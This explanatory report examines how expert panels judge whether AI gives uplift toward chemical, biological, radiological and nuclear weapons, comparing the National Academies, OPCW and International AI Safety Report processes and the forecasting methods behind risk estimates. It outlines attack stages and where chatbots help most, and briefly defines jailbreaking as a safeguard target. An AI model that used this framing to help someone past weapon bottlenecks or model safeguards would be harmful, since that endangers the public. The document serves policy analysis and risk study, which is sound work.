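# Expert panels on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from advanced AI, and their influence on policy

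## What are these expert panels, and what are they asked to judge?

Expert panels on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks from advanced AI are groups of scientists, security specialists and forecasters who advise on whether AI makes CBRN weapons easier to obtain, and if so, for whom and by how much. Governments, treaty organisations and AI companies convene them. Much of this work dates from 2023 or later. In autumn 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for two such assessments, and governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, which led to a third assessment.

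For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters a typical question: how likely is a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people? They also estimated how that probability would change if large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquired certain abilities.

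There are almost no past cases from which to estimate biological risk. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that deliberate and accidental biological events have been rare. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States as the nearest precedent. The letters killed five people and infected 17 others, and investigators concluded that the culprit had specialist knowledge and highly sophisticated laboratory equipment. One attack by a trained person, years before modern AI, is no basis for estimating how often untrained people with chatbots might carry out attacks. It is also unclear why attacks have been rare. Perhaps few people want to carry one out, or perhaps more want to but cannot. AI advice matters mainly in the second case.

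Secrecy and legal limits also make evidence hard to get. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that governments often classify the relevant data, particularly on how states use AI, and that researchers who test how much AI helps with real weapons work may break national security law or a treaty. The technology is also new and changes faster than researchers can measure it, so they may learn little about next year's models from a careful experiment on this year's. Panels therefore have to reason about how an attack would work and at which steps an AI model would make a difference.

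### Four kinds of weapon

A nuclear weapon gets its explosive force from splitting or fusing atoms. The main obstacle for an attacker is obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium, because producing either takes large industrial plants, which states guard. The basic physics has been public for decades, and a clearer explanation of it does very little to help someone who lacks the material.

Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Hospitals and industry use such material, so it is easier to obtain than the fuel for a nuclear bomb, but an attacker must still acquire a strong source and survive handling it. An attack is more likely to cause contamination and disruption than mass death.

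An attacker who wants to use chemical weapons, which are poisons, faces several obstacles. Many countries regulate the main ingredients. Making a toxic substance in quantity takes equipment and a chemist's skill. The attacker must then deliver a harmful dose to people, which is difficult in open air.

Biological weapons are disease-causing organisms, or toxins that organisms produce. Because living agents multiply, the amount of starting material matters less than it does for a poison, and skill matters more. The attacker has to obtain the agent, grow it, keep it viable and deliver it in a way that infects people. Even a successful attack may not start an epidemic. The National Academies observe that many of the pathogens that past programmes developed as weapons do not spread readily from person to person.

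AI models supply advice and designs, but not materials such as uranium. This is probably the simplest explanation for why so much of the panels' effort goes into biology, where know-how makes up a larger share of what an attacker lacks.

### From intention to attack

Analysts usually divide an attack into stages. Chin models a biological attack as design, production and release, which lead to harm. A fuller version, which fits all four kinds of weapon, begins with a person or group who intends to attack. They choose a method, plan the attack, obtain materials and equipment, make the weapon, check that it works and deliver it. Doctors and emergency services can still limit the damage afterwards.

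A chatbot helps most with planning, because it can find, sort and explain published material faster than a novice could with a search engine. It can also help an attacker work out what has gone wrong during production. It helps much less with getting regulated materials or a place to work. The US Department of Homeland Security still considered access to laboratories a hurdle in its 2024 report on all four kinds of weapon, according to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). Somebody also has to make and test a design before anyone knows whether it has any practical use, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes about AI-generated biological designs.

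Production is the hardest stage to judge because so much of it depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. A cook learns to tell by touch when dough is ready, for example, which a recipe does not teach. If laboratory work depends mostly on such knowledge, a chatbot offers only better written instructions. Bengio and colleagues write that models can now supply some tacit knowledge, and that those that process video and sound can give tailored advice while the user works.

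Automation could also reduce the laboratory skill people need, regardless of what a chatbot can teach them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, considers laboratories in which machines do the handling and customers send instructions remotely.

### Uplift and baseline

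Panels call the help that AI gives *uplift*: the extra success a person has at a task with an AI model, compared with the same person without it. What the person could do without it is the *baseline*. (Usage varies a little. The Congressional Research Service speaks of an increase in a person's knowledge or skills, and a person can of course know more and still fail.)

In a hypothetical trial, 100 people attempt a laboratory task with the internet but no AI, and 5 succeed. Another 100 people, otherwise similar, attempt it with the internet and an AI model, and 10 succeed. The model has doubled the success rate, but it has also raised the rate by only five percentage points, and 90 of the 100 people still fail. Both descriptions are correct, but they would leave very different impressions on readers who saw only one of them.

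The choice of baseline matters just as much. If a third group had neither AI nor the internet, and 2 of its 100 members succeeded, the model would appear to increase successes fivefold compared with that group, although internet access would account for three of the eight extra successes. The participants' skill matters too. Experts may already succeed so often that a model has little room to help, or they may be the only people able to use its advice. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes capable attackers more efficient or brings in novices. Chance also affects the results. With groups of 100, a gap of five or more successes would occur in roughly one trial in five even if the model had no effect.

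It is illegal to run such a trial with an actual weapon, so researchers often use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. The panel has to judge how far success at the substitute task would translate to success with a real weapon.

How much uplift at one task raises the risk of attack also depends on the other stages. For example, an attacker might have a 90% chance of planning well, a 10% chance of then getting the materials, a 10% chance of then making the weapon and a 50% chance of then delivering it. The chance of getting through every stage is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0045, or 45 in 10,000. A model that made planning perfect would raise this to 50 in 10,000, while one that doubled the chance of making the weapon would raise it to 90. These figures are invented, but they show why a model with an impressive score on a knowledge test may raise the risk only slightly,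 and why modest help at a bottleneck may raise it more. More people might also try if a model made the task look feasible to those who would otherwise have given up.

### Frontier models and biological design tools

This literature covers two kinds of AI. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They answer questions in ordinary language on almost any subject, and the main worry is that they explain, plan and troubleshoot for people who lack training. Biological design tools are models trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. The worry about these tools is mainly that a skilled user could design something not found in nature or give a known agent new properties.

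Conclusions about biological design tools often don't apply to general chatbots, and vice versa. The National Academies committee report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* covers biological design tools, which it calls "AI-enabled biological tools", and excludes general chatbots, naming ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama as examples. A politician who cites the report on whether ChatGPT can help a terrorist is therefore misusing it, because it doesn't address that question. Likewise, a trial in which novices use a chatbot reveals little about what an expert could do with a protein-design model.

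The boundary between biological and general-purpose models is not sharp. The committee included language models that developers had trained or adapted on biological data, and it considered future chatbots as assistants that operate other biological software. Bengio and colleagues cover both kinds of AI and count some of the broader biological models as general-purpose. They report that AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks in several steps, can already run specialised tools for users who could not run them alone.

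### Who asks, and who answers

The word "panel" covers at least seven kinds of body, which differ considerably in who sets their questions and what they produce.

A national academy committee answers questions from a government. President Biden's order directed the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private institutions that advise the federal government, to study AI and biosecurity, and the Department of Defense sponsored the work. The committee's published task was to examine how AI can increase biosecurity risks, what it would mean for national security if developers train models on biological data that the US government holds or funds, and how AI applied to biology can reduce the risks. Its members are outside specialists who produce a consensus study, a report whose findings and recommendations they all agree to sign. They saw no classified information and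 did not offer a threat assessment, so the report covers what the tools can do, not who might want to misuse them. The Homeland Security report came out of the same order, but it was a government department's direct response to the president. Axios (2024), in *DHS*, reported that the report went to the White House in April 2024.

Treaty organisations have their own advisers. The OPCW has a standing Scientific Advisory Board, and its Director-General can ask for a temporary working group when a subject needs closer study. According to Hotchkiss and Clapham, he draws up the group's terms of reference (the written questions and limits) with its chair. The group on AI, which worked through 2025, had three board members and 12 outside experts, including a Google DeepMind researcher and an Austrian army colonel. One of its questions was "what can be done now that was not possible before?" The questions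 went beyond misuse, and several concerned how the OPCW could use AI in its own inspections and training. The group kept to science and produced a report with recommendations. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026) describes political considerations as a matter for the Director-General and the treaty's member states.

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the Bletchley summit and has the support of many governments, but it is not based on a treaty. More than 30 writers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio review existing research, and nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations comment on drafts. The writers have full discretion over the content and make no specific policy recommendations, so the report is closer to a literature review than to a committee's advice.

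Forecasting panels give numerical answers to questions, which the organiser usually writes. The panels include both specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. Outside groups sometimes request forecasts. In August 2025 Active Site, which was running a trial of whether language models improve people's laboratory skills, approached the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes how forecasters then predicted the trial's result. These predictions could be checked against the result, which is unusual and valuable.

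An invited workshop is much less formal. An official or institution picks the guests, they talk for a day or two, and the host publishes a summary that need not commit anyone to its conclusions. The OPCW's Director-General held one in April 2024 with 10 outside experts, two of them members of his advisory board, and announced the working group on AI three months later.

Commissions of former officials rely more on political experience than on laboratory expertise. Some answer to a legislature, while others, such as the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in Washington, appoint themselves and are funded by donations. Former senator Joseph Lieberman and Tom Ridge, the first US secretary of homeland security, led that commission when it began in 2014. It writes recommendations for Congress and the White House on biological threats in general.

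Finally, AI companies hire reviewers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hired the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific in 2023 to test what its chatbot would reveal. In arrangements like this, the company sets the question, specialists test the model or comment on the company's own tests, and their findings go to the people who decide whether and how to release the model. Bengio and colleagues found that published results of chemical and biological evaluations vary widely in detail, and that some results are withheld because they are sensitive.

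## How does a panel get from evidence to an agreed finding?

Most panels follow similar steps. Someone writes the questions, picks the members and asks about their outside interests. The members then gather evidence, write a draft and settle their disagreements, and outsiders usually comment on the text before publication. Three of the bodies introduced above publish enough about their procedures for readers to follow them: the National Academies committee behind *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, the OPCW's working group on AI, and the team that writes the *International AI Safety Report*. They differ most in who must agree to the final text.

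### Setting the questions

At the National Academies, the sponsor of a study helps to write its questions. Staff and board members work with the sponsor on the "statement of task" (the terms of reference) and on the study's length and cost, according to the National Academy of Engineering, one of the three academies. A committee of the governing board then has to approve the statement, and its review often leads to changes. Panel members are chosen only after this, because the task determines what expertise they need.

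The Department of Defense and the National Academy of Sciences paid for the AI study. In June 2024, officials from the Pentagon and the National Security Council told the committee that they wanted a balanced account of benefits and risks. The task centred on whether AI tools trained on biological data could help someone design agents that cause epidemics or pandemics. Committee members have some freedom to broaden their task, and this committee also considered smaller, local threats. According to the National Academies, it left out general chatbots, as well as any AI that might raise biological risks in some way other than design.

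The OPCW's Director-General asked for much more. His terms of reference listed six technical areas, from planning chemical synthesis to training inspectors. For each one, he asked what had become possible, which obstacles remained, and what factors outside the technology might speed or slow its adoption. Six further questions dealt with the treaty, including what warning signs might reveal misuse, and he could add more questions later. The OPCW group looked at current and near-term technology and set aside more speculative possibilities.

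The *International AI Safety Report* has the looser mandate of giving governments a shared scientific understanding of advanced AI. After consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI. They dropped the first edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

None of the three panels was asked to look at nuclear or radiological risks. The Academies committee dealt with biology and the OPCW group with chemistry, and the *International AI Safety Report* has a section on biological and chemical risks but none on nuclear or radiological ones. A speaker from the International Atomic Energy Agency did address the OPCW group, but about how nuclear inspectors use AI in their own work. If a reader finds nothing about dirty bombs in these reports, that doesn't mean the experts examined the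 risk and found little to worry about.

### Choosing members and disclosing interests

The Academies committee had 12 members. Its co-chairs were Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, and Lynda Stuart, a physician who runs the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington. The others included a virologist, an immunologist, computer scientists, a bioethicist and several people from industry. All served as individuals, not as representatives of their employers.

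Three of the committee's 12 members had also worked on the Academies' 2018 study of synthetic biology, which Imperiale chaired. The new committee used that study's framework for judging how worrying a capability is, which saved time and makes the two reports easier to compare. But people who helped design a framework may be less likely than others to notice its gaps.

The Academies' formal rule is to exclude a candidate who has a conflict of interest unless they can find nobody else with the necessary expertise who is available and free of conflicts. In that case, under the National Academies policy, they must disclose the conflict when they form the committee and again in its report. Until 2017, they published such disclosures only online, not in the report, according to The Scientist's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*. They judge a conflict against the committee's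 task, so the same shareholding might disqualify someone from one study but not another. They also keep checking for conflicts after appointing members, according to their account of the study process (National Academies, 2016).

The Director-General appointed Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the consultancy Accenture, a member of his Scientific Advisory Board, to chair the OPCW group. The 15 members came from 14 states and worked in universities, the technology and chemical industries and, in one case, an army. The membership annex lists their employers but not their financial interests.

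Over 100 people contribute to the *International AI Safety Report*, counting the writers, the senior advisers and the advisory panel of nominees. The published list of countries that nominated panel members includes China but not the United States. No writer lists a leading commercial AI developer as an employer, though these companies take part later as reviewers.

### Gathering the evidence

All three bodies work mainly from other people's research. The Academies committee reviewed the literature, commissioned a background paper on AI models for biology, and heard 21 outside speakers at three public meetings between August and October 2024. The published agendas show a fairly wide range of views. John Jumper of Google DeepMind, who shared a Nobel Prize that year for predicting protein structures, spoke on the first day, and so did Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a group that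 campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI. Another speaker, the protein designer David Baker, came from the institute that Stuart runs. Such overlaps would be hard to avoid in a small field.

The OPCW group held three full meetings in 2025, in The Hague in April and September and in Shanghai in June, with regular online meetings in between. It heard 26 presentations, half from invited experts and half from inside the group or the OPCW. Group members gave 10, and OPCW staff gave three, on verification and inspections. The staff presentations are useful because a recommendation that ignores how inspectors work is unlikely to succeed.

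Bengio and colleagues reviewed research published before December 2025. They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on predictions of what AI will be able to do. They also developed four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. They list the gaps where the evidence is thin.

### Drafting and settling disagreement

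At their first meeting, members of the OPCW group discussed how to handle each other's contributions and agreed to aim for consensus on everything they produced, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025). The chair and vice-chair divided the work among four subgroups, on synthesis and automation, data management, prediction and sensors, and training.

In September each subgroup's leader presented draft recommendations to the whole group. Members asked questions, agreed to go ahead with the drafts, and left duplicates and conflicting language to be sorted out over the following weeks. The chair, vice-chair and subgroup leaders planned to meet again before the end of the year to merge the texts, then send the result to everyone, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025).

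The group also used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to combine members' contributions into draft text. An annex to the final report praises this approach and stresses that human experts made the decisions. But combining 15 people's notes this way may hide disagreements, so it matters a lot how carefully the members read the draft.

In September one subgroup discussed the need for a governance framework linked to the chemical weapons treaty, with provisions on the transparency and auditing of AI systems, but none of the final report's 16 recommendations calls for one. The closest recommendations are for the OPCW to identify suitable governance mechanisms as it monitors automated laboratories, and to promote governance among companies that sell synthesis-planning software. The final report says the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, which may fully explain the omission. The published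 papers don't show whether anyone objected to the framework, or how many members would have preferred to recommend it.

This is the usual drawback of consensus. Suppose nine members of a 12-person committee think a tool is many years away from being dangerous, and three think it is one year away. All 12 can probably sign a sentence saying that the tool isn't dangerous today and the government should keep watching it. That sentence may well be true, but it leaves out both the three members' warning and the nine members' confidence. What a consensus finding asserts therefore deserves a lot of weight, since people who disagree about much else were willing to sign it, but its omissions are very weak evidence of what the members think.

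An Academies report is subject to this pressure too, and it becomes the institution's official position. Members can speak more freely afterwards. A week after publication, Alexander Titus, a committee member, wrote in The Connected Ideas Project's *The Real Risks, and Real Promise, of AI in Biotech* that AI's risks to biosecurity "are often overstated in comparison to its limitations". He also called the idea that AI will enable amateurs to develop sophisticated biological threats "highly speculative". He may be right, but the committee had not studied the chatbots an amateur would be most likely to use.

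Nobody has to endorse the *International AI Safety Report*. According to a disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it. He and his writers can therefore describe both sides of a dispute without resolving it. On jobs, for example, they report that some economists expect new work to replace what is lost to AI, while others expect employment and wages to fall substantially.

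The chair and the writers decide which minority views to include, and a reviewer whose objection they reject has no vote. A chair with strong opinions could therefore skew a report like this more easily than one member could sway a committee. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps because contributors have less to disagree about.

### Review and publication

The Academies have the strictest review of the three. Once all the authors are satisfied with a draft, reviewers receive the full text and the statement of task, so they can judge whether the committee answered the question. The authors must consider every comment. Under the National Academies guidelines for review, one or two outside experts then evaluate the revised document as arbiters. The committee does not know who the reviewers are during the review, according to the National Academies' *Principles and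 Practices That Guide Our Work*.

Nine people reviewed the AI report, and two more oversaw the review. The published report names all eleven, but the National Academies neither asked the reviewers to endorse the conclusions nor showed them the final draft.

The *International AI Safety Report* has many more reviewers, but they have less power. Subject specialists read early drafts. The advisory panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society groups then read a consolidated version. The writers consider all the feedback and use it "where appropriate". Their account of the process mentions no independent arbiter.

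The main check on the OPCW group's findings comes from its parent body, the Scientific Advisory Board, three of whose members were in the group. The terms of reference call for the board to consider the findings and for recommendations to go to the Director-General. The report's annexes list the group's members and invited speakers, but no outside reviewers.

| | National Academies committee | OPCW working group | Bengio and colleagues |
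|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the questions | Academies staff and boards, with the sponsor | The Director-General | Governments at Bletchley gave a broad mandate; the team narrowed the scope after consultation |
| Who wrote the report | 12 members | 15 members from 14 states | Over 30 writers, with over 100 contributors in all |
| Main evidence | Literature and 21 outside speakers | 26 presentations and members' own research in four subgroups | Published research, forecasts and scenarios |
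| Who had to agree | The whole committee | The whole group | No one beyond the chair and writers |
| Outside review | Nine reviewers and two overseers | Parent advisory board | Government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society |
| Main omissions | General chatbots, attackers' intentions, classified information | Weapons other than chemical ones, distant technology | Narrow AI tools, nuclear and radiological weapons |
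| Last evidence | Final hearing, October 2024 | Final full meeting, September 2025 | Research published before December 2025 |
| Publication | March 2025 | March 2026 | February 2026 |

### Do members with industry ties bias the findings?

Several members of the 2025 Academies committee had links to companies with a stake in the subject. According to the biographies in the National Academies' *Assessing and Navigating Biosecurity Concerns and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence Use*, Heidi Howard led Google DeepMind's CBRN evaluations of language models, though the list of members at the front of the report gives only her university post. Ethan Jackson ran Microsoft's AI platform for biosecurity, and Patrick Boyle was chief scientific officer of Ginkgo Bioworks, which engineers cells for other companies. Gigi Gronvall, of Johns Hopkins University, had spent just over a week as an expert research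 participant for OpenAI.

A newer Academies committee on preparedness for novel biological threats continues the practice. The National Academies' *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 members, including Samantha Arnett, who investigates possible CBRN misuse of OpenAI's models, and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft. The page also discloses that the chair, Ann Arvin, owns stock in Vir Biotechnology, where she used to head research.

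Critics have faulted the Academies over panel members' conflicts of interest before, though not over AI. POGO (2021), a watchdog group in Washington, examined a 14-member committee in a dispute about drug companies and counted two members with disclosed conflicts and seven more with undisclosed ties. It also cited reports that nine of the 19 panel members for a 2011 study on pain relief had financial ties within three years of working on it. Neither case proves that money changed a finding, but both suggest that a disclosure rule reveals only the ties that the institution counts as conflicts and that members choose to report.

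The argument for including company employees is that they know things outsiders don't. Arnett sees how people try to misuse a widely used model. Wittmann led research on how AI-designed proteins could get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order, and contributed to better checks. A committee without such people could easily recommend a safeguard that already exists or one that can't work. Since every member has to agree to the text, no single member can write a company's preferences into it.

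But a panel member who can't add a sentence to a consensus report alone can sometimes block one. If company employees do influence a report, they are more likely to keep a recommendation out than to get a false statement in, and readers have almost no way to detect the omission. The argument that a member can't add claims alone is therefore more persuasive for descriptions of what a system can do than for advice on how governments should regulate the companies that make it.

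Bengio and colleagues give companies a smaller role than the OPCW does. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 report but did not supply its writers. This provides some inside knowledge without giving any company a veto, although reviewers can choose what to point out. On the OPCW's panel, Google DeepMind and a smaller firm, Chemical.AI, each supplied a member and an invited speaker, and the DeepMind member led the subgroup that dealt most fully with misuse.

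People outside industry have interests too. A biosecurity centre may raise money more easily when funders are worried, and a scientist who builds protein-design tools has reasons to want few restrictions on them. Disclosure rules mostly cover financial interests and are worse at capturing a career spent arguing for one side.

### Can readers check the evidence?

CBRN panels constantly come across information hazards, which are true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. For example, the OPCW group heard a case study on how well AI plans ways to make ingredients for newly controlled chemicals. The complete results would help inspectors know what to look for, but might also help someone make the chemicals.

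Critics object that when nobody can check a finding, readers have to rely on the reputation of the people who signed it. An outsider can't tell whether "the evidence is limited" means that researchers found little or that officials would not let the panel see much.

The Academies committee avoided part of this problem by using no classified information. Readers can look up its sources, but the committee could not consider what intelligence agencies know about would-be attackers. The most direct evidence on AI may increasingly be secret as well. In an October 2024 memorandum, issued while the committee was at work, the White House directed several US agencies to plan classified tests of what AI models can do with chemical and biological threats, and a later committee under the same limits would not see the results.

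The main defence of secrecy is that other people can check the evidence on the public's behalf. A panel can show sensitive results to reviewers with security clearance and publish the method and overall conclusion without the dangerous details. This is reasonable as long as the reviewers are independent and the panel says what they examined; otherwise, the public has to trust the finding because of who signed it.

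Ordinary journal articles can be hazardous too, so the problem is not limited to classified work. In April 2025 the National Academies held a workshop on how to weigh the benefits of publishing computer studies of biological systems, including AI-generated ones, against the biosecurity risks. *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records the workshop. This type of Academies publication reports participants' opinions and carries no institutional endorsement, so it does not settle the question for journals or panels.

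The Academies keep draft reports and reviewers' comments confidential to protect the committee's deliberations, not to guard information about weapons. This probably makes reviewers franker, particularly about colleagues in a small field. But readers would learn a lot about how firm the consensus was from a short note on which findings the reviewers disputed most, and the note would reveal no dangerous biology.

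### How quickly do the reports date?

A panel's evidence is months old by the time it publishes. The gap was shortest for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, at about two months. The Academies report came out five months after the last public hearing, although the committee was still consulting some web pages in November 2024. The OPCW group published about six months after its last full meeting. Its report's footnotes cite pages consulted as late as February 2026, but those I checked concern AI governance, not chemistry.

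The delay between requesting a report and receiving it is much longer. President Biden's order called for the Academies study in October 2023, and the report appeared about 17 months later. The OPCW's Director-General announced his working group in July 2024 and received its report 20 months later.

AI can change considerably in such periods. Bengio and colleagues note that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. If that pace were steady, the length of these tasks would grow by more than half during a five-month gap. Progress on weapons-related tasks may be slower, but a report's statements about what models cannot do are still the most likely to be wrong by the time a minister reads them.

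One defence of panels is that they describe more than current models. They may also find that an attacker still needs a laboratory, or that nobody has collected the data needed to train a certain kind of model. Such findings stay useful for as long as they are true, and readers can check whether they still are. Careful review also takes time, and a faster report with more mistakes might be less useful to governments.

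The three institutions have tried different remedies. The OPCW published summaries of its group's meetings while the group was still working, though the summary of the April meeting came out in June and that of the September meeting in December. Bengio and colleagues produced their second edition 13 months after the first and opened it with a list of what had changed. The Academies have set up the new preparedness committee and also offer "rapid expert consultations", in which a few specialists address a narrow question. These contain no policy recommendations, and the Academies review them before release.

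The OPCW group concluded that no single, time-limited assessment could be enough. It recommended continued monitoring through periodic staff assessments, meetings of experts or smaller groups within the Scientific Advisory Board. The board is a standing body and can return to a subject at any time, but that does not guarantee quick action. The board recommended in 2018 that the OPCW keep assessing AI, held a workshop on the subject in 2022 and urged close monitoring again in 2023, but the working group did not start until 2025.

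## How are experts' judgements turned into probabilities, and how accurate have they been?

Committees mostly report in words. A minister who reads that AI may lower the barriers to biological weapons can't tell whether the committee thinks the yearly risk of a disaster has risen by 10% or tenfold. Forecasting panels instead ask experts for numbers, a procedure called expert elicitation. The numbers are often less precise than they look, but they show how much experts disagree, and in a few cases later events have shown who was closer to the truth.

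### From a question to a set of estimates

An organiser first needs a question with a checkable answer. "Will a human-caused epidemic kill more than 100,000 people in 2028?" is much better than "Will AI make bioterrorism easier?", which people could argue about indefinitely. Even with the better question, somebody may still have to rule on a doubtful case. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity and wanted forecasts of how often pathogens would escape from laboratories, although nobody can be certain where some outbreaks began. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, experts would estimate the chance that each outbreak came from a laboratory, and an outbreak with a 30% chance would count as 0.3 of an escape.

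Participants then answer alone. Most start with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before, but deciding which events to count takes judgement. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters disagreed about whether to count only confirmed, successful biological attacks or to include attempts and suspected cases. Most counted only attacks that met the question's definition, which gave a base rate of zero for most of the questions on biological weapons. Because such attacks could still happen, they then had to rely on arguments about technology and motive.

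The organiser can also ask for conditional estimates, such as how likely the epidemic is if AI models reach a stated ability or if governments adopt a given safeguard. The gap between a person's conditional and unconditional answers roughly shows how much that person thinks the condition matters.

Next, participants usually get a chance to revise their estimates. In the Delphi method, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces to work by Dalkey and Helmer in 1963, they do this over several rounds after seeing one another's anonymous estimates. Because the estimates are anonymous, a junior researcher needn't defer to a famous one. The rounds can also reveal that two people who seem to disagree have read the question differently. But people may move their estimates towards the middle without having learned anything, which brings the final estimates closer together without making them more accurate.

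In the 2022 tournament, 169 participants made individual forecasts, then discussed them openly in teams, which wrote down the strongest arguments for the team's median forecast and for higher and lower figures. The institute kept the questions about the deadliest pathogens out of these discussions because written arguments might have become information hazards. Participants answered those questions in private surveys, without giving reasons. This was probably the right decision, but it meant that the most alarming estimates were scrutinised less than any others.

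Those estimates also depended heavily on who gave them. According to Williams, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from pathogens by 2100 at 0.012%, while the median of seven biorisk experts was 1.01%, over 80 times as high. The institute had recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, so they were probably more worried than most people in their field.

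### Combining the answers

Suppose that five experts put the annual risk of a large epidemic at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median, or middle answer, is 0.3%, and the ordinary mean is about 2.3%. A third, less familiar option is the geometric mean of odds. The organiser converts each probability to odds (1% becomes 1 to 99), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability, which gives about 0.32%.

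The five experts haven't changed their minds about anything, but the organiser can publish a figure seven times higher by choosing the mean. The rules also respond differently to extreme answers:

| | Original answers | Highest answer rises from 10% to 20% | Lowest answer falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 2.3% | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.32% | 0.38% | 0.13% |

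One extreme answer or misplaced decimal point can't move the median much, but this also means the median gives little weight to an outlier who might know something the others don't. If a government thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right, it should act on the mean, because a one-in-five chance that the true risk is 10% is serious in itself. The geometric mean suits very small probabilities because it treats the step from 0.01% to 0.1% as about as large as the step from 0.1% to 1%. However, a single tiny enough answer can drag it down.

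The Forecasting Research Institute mostly publishes medians. A headline figure of 0.3% is therefore the panel's middle estimate, and the mean could be much higher.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Once the outcome is clear, organisers can score the forecasts. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64.

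Checking forecasts against outcomes works badly for catastrophes. If two forecasters put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.1% and 1%, both look accurate after a year without one. The record would favour the lower forecast by ten to one only after roughly 250 years without an epidemic.

Organisers therefore add questions that will have answers soon, and hope that people who do well on those are also better at the others. Nobody knows how far this is true. Williams points out that superforecasters earned their reputation largely on short-run questions, and that their skill may not carry over to longer-run ones.

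### The 2025 forecasts of AI and epidemics

The best-known numbers on AI and biological weapons come from the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 study of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory biology only. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 78% had a doctorate.

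For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the unconditional probability that a human-caused epidemic in 2028 would kill more than 100,000 people, then for the probability under each of 13 scenarios about what AI could do. For the conditional forecasts that the institute charted, participants had to imagine that models achieved the result described in the scenario in the first quarter of 2026.

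The median expert put the unconditional risk at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The estimate rose by similar amounts for a few other capabilities, and the superforecasters gave similar answers to the experts.

In another scenario, AI enabled half of a group of non-experts to make a particular live virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that case, but at 0.4% if two kinds of safeguard were also in place. First, developers would have to keep their models proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them, and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into giving answers that its developer has blocked). Second, suppliers of made-to-order DNA and RNA would be legally required to screen their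 customers and orders.

The forecast fall to 0.4% is encouraging, but it depends on the safeguards working and governments enforcing them. No one has tested the package, so the experts could easily have misjudged how well it would perform. Whether governments should adopt it depends partly on its costs, which the forecasts don't cover.

### What do these figures imply in deaths?

Multiplying each probability by 100,000 deaths gives 300 expected deaths a year for the unconditional risk of 0.3% and 1,500 for the 1.5% risk. In the other scenario, the two safeguards reduce expected deaths from 1,250 to 400. These are averages over many possible years, nearly all without such an epidemic and a few in which one kills at least 100,000 people.

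The calculation is too low in one respect, because the question asked about epidemics that kill *more than* 100,000 people, and some would kill far more. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti estimates that a certain improvement in novices' abilities, together with strong results in a study of attack planning, might raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%, an increase he equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing 10,000 by half a percentage point gives an average of two million deaths per epidemic. At that severity, the institute's increase from 0.3% to 1.5% would mean 24,000 additional expected deaths a year, not 1,200. Experts and forecasters who reviewed Righetti's work gave similar median ranges, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

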